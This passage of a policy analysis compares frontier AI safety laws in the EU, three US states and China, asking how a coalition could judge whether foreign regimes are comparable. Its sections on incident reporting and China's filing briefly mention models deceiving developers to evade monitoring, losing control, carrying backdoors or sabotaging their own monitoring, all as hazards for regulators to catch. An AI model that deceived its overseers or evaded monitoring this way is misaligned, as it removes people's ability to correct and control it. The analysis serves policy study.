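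The ranking of regimes can depend on probabilities that nobody agrees on. Suppose regime P halves the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill a million people, while regime Q does nothing about epidemics but prevents 50 deaths a year from ordinary accidents. If the chance of the epidemic without rules is 1 in 1,000, regime P prevents an average of 500 deaths a year and is ten times as good as Q. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, P prevents an average of 5 and is a tenth as good. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is realistic, and there is no record of past AI-assisted epidemics that could settle it.

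Climate economists have a milder form of this problem, with far better data. To estimate how much a policy cut emissions, they need a forecast of emissions without it. Aldy and Pizer compared forecasts published in 2000 with actual emissions in 2010, and the errors were large enough that a government could choose a flattering forecast and still look credible. Valuing the damage is no easier. Aldy and colleagues say the difficulty of agreeing on the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of emissions, is one obstacle to using it as a benchmark.

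If a club fell back on measuring harm that has already happened, it would confuse good rules with luck. In 2012, Russia's greenhouse gas emissions were 32 per cent below their 1990 level, which would make Russia look like a leader on climate. But the fall came from economic upheaval after the Cold War, and emissions rose by 12 per cent between 1997 and 2012. Similarly, a country may have had no serious AI accidents because its rules are excellent or because it has no frontier developers.

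### The price of liability insurance

An insurer has to estimate expected harm too, and it loses money if its estimate is too low. Catalini and colleagues expect liability underwriting, or insuring what AI systems do, to become a scarce and valuable service in an economy where AI does most tasks cheaply. If such a market developed, a club could compare what developers in different countries paid for the same cover. Each premium would be an amount actually paid, which the club could check against the policy.

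But an insurer prices only the losses it has agreed to pay, so its premium can barely reflect the catastrophic risk that frontier safety rules are mainly about. Suppose two developers each buy $1 billion of cover, and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that costs $1 billion. The first also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Since the insurer would pay at most $1 billion either way, its expected payouts are $11 million for the first developer and $10.1 million for the second, a difference of about 9 per cent. The expected losses to society are $1.01 billion and $110 million, so the first developer is about nine times as dangerous.

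Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI lets shared blind spots spread. A shared flaw could bring an insurer claims from many customers at once, which is a good reason to exclude such losses from the policy.

Premiums also depend on courts. Where victims rarely win compensation, insurers expect few claims and can charge little, even if the models are dangerous. If a government strengthened its liability law, premiums might rise and make the country look less safe. The measure also couldn't score countries that have no market in AI insurance.

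### Why the weights decide the ranking

If none of these quantities is enough, a club could score several things and combine the scores. Aldy and colleagues note that a combined measure of climate effort would need a formula, perhaps like the one for the human development index, which merges health, education and income. Aldy and Pizer recommend looking at a set of measures side by side, as economists do with growth, unemployment and interest rates. That seems sensible when governments review one another's pledges, but a club has to grant or refuse access, so someone in it must eventually decide which measures matter most.

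Much depends on that decision. Aldy and colleagues used an economic model to assess four of the climate pledges that governments made before the 2015 Paris conference, and each row of the table ranks them differently.

| Measure of the pledge | United States | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions compared with 1990 | −15% | −40% | +354% | −28% |
| Emissions compared with 2005 | −27% | −35% | +117% | +14% |
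| Yearly change in emissions per unit of GDP, 2015–2030 | −3.5% | −3.4% | −4.3% | −5.8% |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | about 0 | about 0 |

The EU ranks first on three of these measures but last on emissions per unit of GDP, where Russia ranks first. Choosing a different measure can therefore move a country from the bottom of the list to the top, even when all the figures are accurate.

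Weighted sums have the same weakness. Imagine that a club scores two AI regimes from 0 to 10 on testing before release, incident reporting, and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, not the weights in the sum). Regime A gets 8, 3 and 4, and regime B gets 4, 7 and 6.

A club that cares most about testing might give it a weight of 0.5 and the other two duties 0.25 each:

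- A: 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.75
- B: 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.25

A club that trusted tests less might use 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4:

- A: 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.4
- B: 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.0

B now wins comfortably, though the regimes haven't changed. If the two other duties share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever testing counts for more than three-sevenths (about 43 per cent) of the total. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show whether testing deserves 40 per cent, which favours B, or 45, which favours A.

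The weights set how many points on one duty make up for a point on another. Under the first set, one point of testing makes up for two points of incident reporting, and under the second, for half a point. To justify either ratio, the club would need to know how much harm a point on each duty prevents, which is the estimate it already lacked. A sum also lets a high score on one duty make up for a low score on another, even when it can't in practice. A regime that scored 10 on testing and 1 on each of the others would get 5.5 under the first set of weights and beat B, even though a thief who copied a well-tested model could remove its safeguards.

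Governments would presumably push for the weights that suited them, just as Resources expects each country to prefer the climate measures that make it look good. Weitzman's check on self-interest would not help much, since a country that is good at testing gains from a higher weight on testing and gives up little. Agreeing on the weights early might help. Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* argues that countries will find it easier to agree on a common measure for carbon now than to reconcile different national rules later. AI safety law is younger than carbon pricing, but governments already know roughly where their own regimes are strong.

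### A minimum on every duty

A club could avoid weights by setting a minimum score for each duty and admitting only regimes that meet every minimum. With a minimum of 4, B is admitted and A fails on incident reporting. By design, A's high score for testing can't make up for that failure. The club can also tell A's government exactly what to fix, and it never has to decide how much testing is worth relative to reporting.

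The club has to decide where to set the minimum. Both regimes pass if it is 3 and fail if it is 5, in B's case because of its testing score. A regime that already meets every minimum also gains nothing by improving further.

The larger drawback of minimums is that they exclude regimes that are strong overall but built differently. Suppose a third country, C, stations government inspectors inside every frontier developer. Because the inspectors see accidents as they happen, C has only a weak reporting law. It scores 9 on testing, 2 on reporting and 9 on security. Its weighted total is 7.25 under the first set of weights and 6.2 under the second, higher than both A's and B's in each case. With a minimum of 4, the club would still reject C and admit B.

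A club that sets a minimum for every duty moves towards requiring equivalent rules, while one that uses a weighted sum can admit regimes that are only comparable. The club could soften the minimums by letting C argue that its inspectors make a reporting law unnecessary. It would then need people who could judge that argument, and C's government would have a strong reason to overstate what its inspectors see. A compromise would be to keep strict minimums for the few duties that nothing else can replace and allow substitutes for the rest. Security of model weights seems a good candidate for a strict minimum, because a developer can neither correct nor recall a stolen model.

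## Comparing legal texts

A club that sets a minimum for each duty has to find out which duties a foreign regime imposes. The easiest evidence to get is the text of the law, because governments publish it and anyone can read it without help from a regulator or developer.

To compare two regimes, an assessor lists the duties in the club's rules and looks for the foreign provision that serves the same purpose as each one. For each pair, the assessor notes which developers and models each provision covers, what triggers the duty, how soon the developer must act, the maximum penalty and the regulator in charge. The assessor should then repeat the comparison starting from the foreign law, which may contain useful duties that the club's rules lack.

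### Four laws side by side

The EU and three American states have frontier AI laws that are similar enough to compare this way. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists four of these duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The Act describes them only broadly, and the details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways.

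The state laws are California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York amended RAISE in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and Illinois enacted a similar law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a template that has effectively become a national standard.

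In the table, "large developers" are frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus any the Commission designates | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety framework | Code: adopt, follow and update one | Large developers publish and follow one | Same as California | Same, from 2028 |
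| Risk assessment | Act: evaluate the model, then assess and reduce its risks | Large developers publish summaries at release | Same as California | Same as California |
| Outside checks | Code: external evaluators, with exceptions | Large developers disclose how far they used evaluators | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Same as New York |
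| Whistleblowers | Separate EU directive | Protected | No provision | Protected |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency management agency; attorney general sues |
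| Start date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

When a cell in such a table is empty, the protection may still exist in another law. RAISE has no section on whistleblowers, but New York's general labour law already protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct. An assessor who read only RAISE would give the state a lower rating for a gap that another statute at least partly fills.

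Provisions with similar names are easy to mistake for equivalents. CSIS discusses Illinois's audits and the Code's external evaluations together, as forms of third-party evaluation. But an evaluator under the Code tests the model, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. A developer that fully follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

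Legal texts are good evidence of scope if read carefully. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above the states' threshold and about fifteen more between that and the EU's lower one, so the EU's duties cover about six times as many models. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so more than three models probably exceed the states' threshold.

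Texts also show what a regulator could do. The Commission can demand information or access to a model, and it can order a recall. None of the three state statutes lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. New York and Illinois do have a licence-like rule, which forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

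Close reading can reveal gaps that a summary would miss. All three states require every frontier developer to report serious incidents, whatever its revenue, but the penalty clauses for failing to report apply only to large developers. A small company that trained a frontier model and hid a serious incident would break the law without risking the $1 million fine.

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. We can't tell from the legal texts whether regulators will impose such fines, which would require enforcement records, or whether the threat of losing $1 million would change the behaviour of a company that size.

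### What the laws have in common

CSIS compared nine documents, including enacted laws, state bills, the EU Code, and commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Four measures kept recurring:

- a safety framework that the developer writes and updates
- publication of that framework, often with redactions
- an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities
- steps to reduce the risks

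Nearly all the documents also require developers to secure their models against theft. They differ much more in the risks they cover. The American texts concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over the model. The EU adds risks to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

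This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drafters did not work independently. CSIS traces it to a small group of companies, academics and campaigners who advised several governments at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code. The group's shared ideas may well be good, but their adoption by four governments does not count as four separate tests. The shared origin also makes these laws unusually easy to match, and someone judging comparability would have more trouble with rules from another tradition, such as China's filing system.

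The shared headings cover different obligations, too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign the Code commit to processes that keep systemic risks "acceptable". The states set no such standard and instead require a large developer to write a safety framework and follow it. Two companies under the same law can therefore have very different obligations, depending on what each one promised. Anyone assessing what SB 53 requires of a particular company would have to read the company's framework as well as the statute.

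Even specialists make mistakes in this kind of comparison. CSIS says Illinois requires incidents to be reported within 15 days, but the enacted law sets a 72-hour deadline. It also says SB 53 applies from January 2027, a year later than the correct date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). And it describes SB 53 as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, although smaller frontier developers have some duties too. The bills changed a lot before they were enacted, which may explain some of these mistakes. A club could catch most such mistakes by asking the foreign government to check a draft of the comparison, since that government would quickly point out any that hurt its case.

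### Which incident-reporting rule is stricter?

Incident reporting looks like the easiest duty to compare, since each law gives developers a deadline in hours or days. The three states also define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. A developer must report when:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
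- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

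California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. Because the three states define incidents the same way, New York and Illinois are stricter than California on this point.

The EU's rule is harder to place. CSIS lists the Code's deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Three invented incidents show how it compares with New York's:

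- A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt. The EU would expect a report within five days, because this is almost certainly a serious cybersecurity breach. New York would not require one.
- A developer loses control of a model and one person dies. New York requires a report within 72 hours, while the Code allows ten days.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which makes a catastrophe more likely, but causes no harm. New York requires a report within 72 hours. The incident fits none of the EU categories that CSIS lists, unless it also counts as a cybersecurity breach.

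One reporting rule is clearly stricter than another only if it covers every incident the other covers and requires each report at least as soon. New York's rule meets both conditions when compared with California's. Neither New York's rule nor the EU's is clearly stricter than the other, because New York's has the shorter deadline and the EU's lists more harms. To rank these two, an assessor would have to decide how much an early report of a death matters compared with any report of a theft.

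A table that recorded only reporting deadlines would miss that RAISE became considerably laxer when it was amended. Both versions set a 72-hour deadline, but the amendment cut the list of reportable events. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a much wider list in the earlier version. It included unauthorised access to model weights, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm.

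A regulator in New York may hear about an accident sooner than one under the Code but learn less about it, because the required reports also differ in content. In the three states, a developer has to give the date, why the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Later corrections are optional. Under the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the developer must also cover the chain of events, the root cause and its response. It then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

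### When officials may accept another law instead

All three state laws already include a small version of the decision a club would face. They let a developer follow a federal standard in place of some state rules if state officials find it "substantially equivalent" or stricter. None of the laws defines "substantially equivalent". Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the clauses leave officials broad discretion. The clauses also reduce the chance that a court would find the state laws in conflict with a future federal law and set them aside.

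California's Office of Emergency Services and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for state requirements, but only for incident reporting. A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the state, and from then on breaking the federal standard also breaks state law. Voluntary federal guidance therefore becomes binding on a developer that opts into it. Officials must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

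Both California and New York can accept a federal standard that doesn't require developers to report to the state. New York, however, requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them. California does not, so it could accept a federal standard and then learn of an accident in its own territory only if the federal government told it.

Illinois went further by saying that its emergency management agency "shall", rather than may, designate federal standards that qualify. Compliance with a designated standard can then count for the whole Act, including safety frameworks and audits. But qualifying is also harder, because the federal standard must match Illinois on all three of incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and independent audits. If Congress passed a strict reporting law without audits, California and New York could accept it for incident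 reporting, while Illinois would have to reject it altogether.

It is unclear whether any state has designated a federal standard yet. Morrison Foerster named none in September 2026 and noted that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so officials have probably had little to assess.

Comparing two federal texts with state laws suggests what such an assessment would involve. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill dated July 2026, would be fairly easy to judge. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require no harm, and a 72-hour deadline. On that reading, the bill covers more incidents than the state laws and requires reports at least as soon, except where the states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. An earlier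 federal draft would be much harder to judge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the draft's definition of an incident broader than the states' in some respects and narrower in others, so officials would have to decide whether the additions made up for the omissions.

### What the clauses offer foreign regimes

The state clauses do not cover foreign law, but if California's did, the EU Code's reporting rules would do well on most points. All the Code's deadlines are 15 days or less, and it covers thefts and environmental damage that California leaves out. It would fall short on two points, because its shortest deadline is two days, where California sets 24 hours for imminent danger, and its list of incidents has no obvious place for a model that deceives its developer without causing harm. An official could defend finding the rules comparable or not comparable,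 and would probably have to ask how EU regulators treat deceptive models in practice.

One American bill would have avoided that problem by having the legislature decide in advance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Alternatively, a developer that had produced a substantially similar protocol could agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, the basis for the Code. Illinois officials would not have had to compare the Code with their own rules or check that the EU enforced it. If the EU later weakened the Code, the liability shield would apparently have stayed in place.

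The EU's AI Act appears to have no clause that would let a frontier developer follow SB 53, or any other foreign law, in place of its EU duties. Article 39 does allow testing bodies outside the EU to do the work of the bodies that certify products under the Act, if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the EU's own requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. But these foreign bodies would still certify products against EU rules, and the article covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, not general-purpose models.

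## China's filing and generative AI rules as a test case

China's AI rules grew out of its system for controlling online information, so they are harder to compare with American and European rules than those are with each other. A company must put a chatbot through an official procedure before offering it to the Chinese public, and the regulator can refuse it. The tests mainly cover political and social content, so a club would have to decide whether the procedure counts as oversight of frontier AI.

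### How a chatbot gets approved

The oldest AI rules that a Beijing company must follow to offer its own language model as a public chatbot took effect in March 2022. They cover recommendation algorithms, which in Chinese law include algorithms that generate content. According to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's guide to Chinese AI regulation, providers must file their algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". This roughly means that the service could shape what many people think or get them to act together. Providers had ten working days after launch to file, so the 2022 rules created a register rather than a licence.

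In August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI services applied the same trigger to chatbots and image generators. Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing but doesn't say that they must come before launch. In practice they do, and companies must register language models and generative AI services before the public can use them, according to bdnews24's *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Apple needed approval too, which it received for iPhones in July 2026 and for tablets and laptops in November. This is the reverse of paper equivalence, because the practice is stricter than the text, and someone who read only the text could miss the strictest part of the regime.

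The Beijing company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It needs a national filing because it trained its own model. If it had built its chatbot on another company's filed model, it would only have needed to register locally.

Most of the work goes into the security assessment. Its main reference is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. A club should therefore check what a Chinese "safety assessment" contains before matching it with a Western duty of the same name.

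Under the standard, an assessor reads the company's technical documents and training records and checks at least 10 per cent of its records on data sources. The assessor also searches at least 4,000 items of training data for personal information and asks the model at least 1,000 questions. The Interim Measures let officials ask where the training data came from, how the company labelled it and how the algorithm works. The three American frontier laws don't give officials comparable access to information about training data. The standard is meant for companies, outside evaluators and regulators, so officials can repeat the company's tests, but how thoroughly they do so isn't public.

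The only recent figure on how long filing takes comes from Beijing. In February 2026, city officials said they had cut the average to two months, partly by offering companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Other cities may be slower.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the latest official totals in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the national total at 748 at the end of 2025, so the regulator accepted nearly 500 services in ten months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 48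 new filings in January and February, compared with 133 in September and October.

These figures count services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that they don't equal the number of models or companies. Most of the services are probably far from the frontier. The totals show that companies routinely go through the procedure, but not how strict it is, because the CAC's announcement doesn't give the number of refusals or any test scores.

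### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every type, with more questions for some groups than for others.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
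| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

Seventeen of the 31 types concern political or social content, and they account for 850 of the 1,130 questions the minimums require. The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting separatism. It also includes promoting terrorism, violence or pornography, which many other countries restrict too. None of the 31 types is specifically about helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or about a model escaping its developer's control.

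A question about making a nerve agent could still come up. An assessor might put it under terrorism, danger to someone's health, or the catch-all type for other content that the law prohibits. A company also has 870 questions left after meeting the minimums and could devote some of them to weapons, but the standard doesn't require it to.

To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The company must judge the model's output before any filter removes bad answers, which makes the test harder to pass than it would be for the finished chatbot.

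Two further question banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. One has at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and the other has at least 500 that it should answer. The test uses at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political.

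A pass mark of 90 per cent suits risks where an occasional bad answer, such as a tasteless stereotype, does limited harm, but it is poorly suited to weapons. Suppose a company's bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 about biological weapons, and the model answers all of them in full. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these questions. If the model got everything else right, it would score about 99 per cent on the main test, even though one of those ten answers might be enough to help someone cause a catastrophe. The refusal test could detect this, but only if the company had also put weapons questions in the bank for that test.

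The standard includes some ordinary cybersecurity requirements. Companies must audit their code, check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave), watch for malicious inputs and separate the systems used for training from those that serve users. These duties help protect the model from attackers and overlap with the American and European rules on model theft, but they don't require companies to test whether the model could attack others.

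GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary. The catalogue entry *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) classes it as a recommended standard. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about an earlier draft, explains that the Interim Measures govern companies directly and the security requirements support those measures. Since the standard's introduction says that it supports filing, a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to get its chatbot accepted. CSET's translators are less sure that this holds for the more demanding parts, because Chinese companies compete and replace their models so quickly.

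### Models the procedure doesn't reach

The procedure applies only to services offered to the public. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and the standard defines a service with the same limit. The Beijing company would not have to file a much more powerful model that it kept for its own engineers.

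This is a serious gap for frontier safety. One of the four dangers on Amodei's list is automated research that speeds up the others, and a developer could run such research entirely in-house. Thieves could also steal a model that the company never released. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

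Services aimed only at foreign customers also seem to fall outside the procedure, so a Chinese company could sell access abroad to a model it had never filed at home. This matters a great deal to a club, because the Chinese rules protect people in mainland China and the club is concerned with models that reach its own residents. It is less clear whether a company has to file when it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. If it also runs a public chatbot on that model, it has to file the chatbot, but publishing the weights alone may not count as offering a service.

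### Which of the newer documents bind developers

China has issued much more on AI since the Interim Measures, and some of it deals directly with frontier hazards. But the documents that cover those hazards most fully are voluntary for developers, which weakens the case for crediting them.

| Document | Does it bind developers? | What it says about frontier hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | The law does, but its AI clause addresses the state | Calls for stronger risk monitoring and supervision |
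| Interim measures on human-like services (July 2026) | Yes | Little, because they protect users from companion-style chatbots |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Probably only through later rules | Human oversight, with recalls in high-risk sectors |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No | Covers weapons and loss of control |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | No | Covers weapons, cyberattack and loss of control |

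The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks highest. *人工智能月刊* (January 2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, describes it as laying a foundation for AI governance. The AI clause commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening its monitoring of risks. It places no specific requirements on developers, so it would be hard for a developer to violate.

The rules on human-like services, which cover chatbots that behave like a friend or partner, took effect in July (Merits & Tree, July bulletin, 2026). The CAC's latest count includes one newly filed service of this kind. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao summarises the year's measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI with the principle that AI should assist people and not "harm, deceive or exploit them", and she sees a shift from broad principles to more operational rules. That shift is real, but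 the rules on human-like services mostly address harm to the person using the chatbot.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, so rules for them come closer to the problem of losing control. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that under the May guidelines, high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety would face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while companies in low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), however, calls the document implementation guidelines rather than regulations, intended partly to spread the use of agents. The mandatory parts probably depend on standards and rules that China has yet to issue. Because the tiers also depend on the sector where a company uses an agent, a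 very capable agent in a low-risk sector could escape the stricter rules.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese officials take frontier hazards seriously. It discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, the CAC guided the project and two organisations under it released the framework. One of them, TC260, also produced GB/T 45654. But the framework imposes no duties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a "toolbox" in preparation for more detailed rules.

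The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. It resembles the safety frameworks of Western developers. The laboratory also runs tests based on it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Chinese researchers can evidently test for the hazards that GB/T 45654 leaves out. Using those tests in a filing would be more a political choice than a technical problem.

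The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds that developers set in advance. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. It presents its writers' views, not the Chinese government's. A general AI law might eventually make some of these ideas legally binding. According to Merits & Tree, China's main planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on such a law.

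### The case for counting it

China can stop a public chatbot before anyone uses it. The American state laws give officials no such power, and an EU recall may come too late, because users may already have copied the model. If the purpose of a safety regime is to let someone other than the developer block a model before it reaches the public, China has achieved that, unlike most Western governments.

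The procedure also covers models that Western laws miss, because it has no compute or revenue threshold. A small company that used distillation could stay below the European and American compute thresholds but would still have to file before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public.

China could fairly easily extend this system to other hazards. Companies already have to update their question banks at least once a month, reassess a model after important updates and keep staff to monitor the service. TC260 could add biological weapons as a 32nd risk and require a perfect score on it. The current standard took about 14 months to develop from a February 2024 technical document.

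Chinese officials may also have more influence than the written rules suggest. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, remark that governments in market democracies have limited influence over industry, a problem they think state-capitalist economies like China's don't face. A regulator worried about a model's biology capabilities could ask for more tests or delay the filing, even though no standard mentions biology. This may already have happened without outsiders hearing about it.

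### The case against

A model that avoids forbidden subjects may still be very dangerous. Tests for frontier hazards measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards weakened or removed, because a determined attacker would try to remove them. GB/T 45654 mainly tests what a model says in response to questions. For a model with published weights, those answers are weak evidence of safety, since anyone with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing.

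The filing rules may even draw effort away from frontier hazards, because a company with a small testing team will work first on the questions it needs to pass. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says that Chinese regulation has focused on generative AI, filing, content moderation and data compliance. Officials who have spent three years on such cases have learned a lot about forbidden speech, but that may not help them judge whether a model could sabotage its own monitoring.

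Outsiders can check very little. The CAC announces which services pass, but not how many fail or whether it has ever refused one because the model was dangerous in the sense a club cares about. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since companies could train their models on them, but this doesn't apply to a count of refusals. Until the CAC publishes such figures, a foreign assessor can't tell whether the examination is demanding or just a formality that takes two months.

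The regulator's power makes its approvals hard for a club to trust. The filing requirement is broad, and officials can hold up a service for political reasons, or to favour a domestic company, without having to prove anything about safety. A club that recognised their approvals would be relying on their private judgement. It would also be recognising a system that requires models to uphold "socialist core values", which would be awkward for a coalition like Amodei's, whose members would have to refuse to use AI for repression.

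### Powers or hazards

Both cases describe the same procedure accurately but differ on what a regime has to do to earn credit. A comparison with California makes the difference easier to see.

| What the club looks for | China's filing procedure | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Official permission before public release | Yes | No |
| Official access to details of training data | Yes, on request | No |
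| Assessment of weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | The standard doesn't name them | Large developers assess them and publish summaries |
| Coverage of models used only inside a company | No | Large developers report on catastrophic risk |

A club would rank China above California if it compared officials' powers (the first two rows), but California above China if it compared the hazards officials use those powers to address (the last two rows). Neither regime is clearly stricter, for the same reason that neither New York's incident rule nor the EU's is.

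A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon could reach the public in both China and California. In China, it could pass every test in the standard if it gave impeccable answers about Chinese politics. Nobody would have to look for the danger, so an official would have to notice it independently and decide to act on it. In California, a large developer would have to assess the danger and publish a summary, but it could still release the model if its own framework allowed that, and nobody in government could stop the release.

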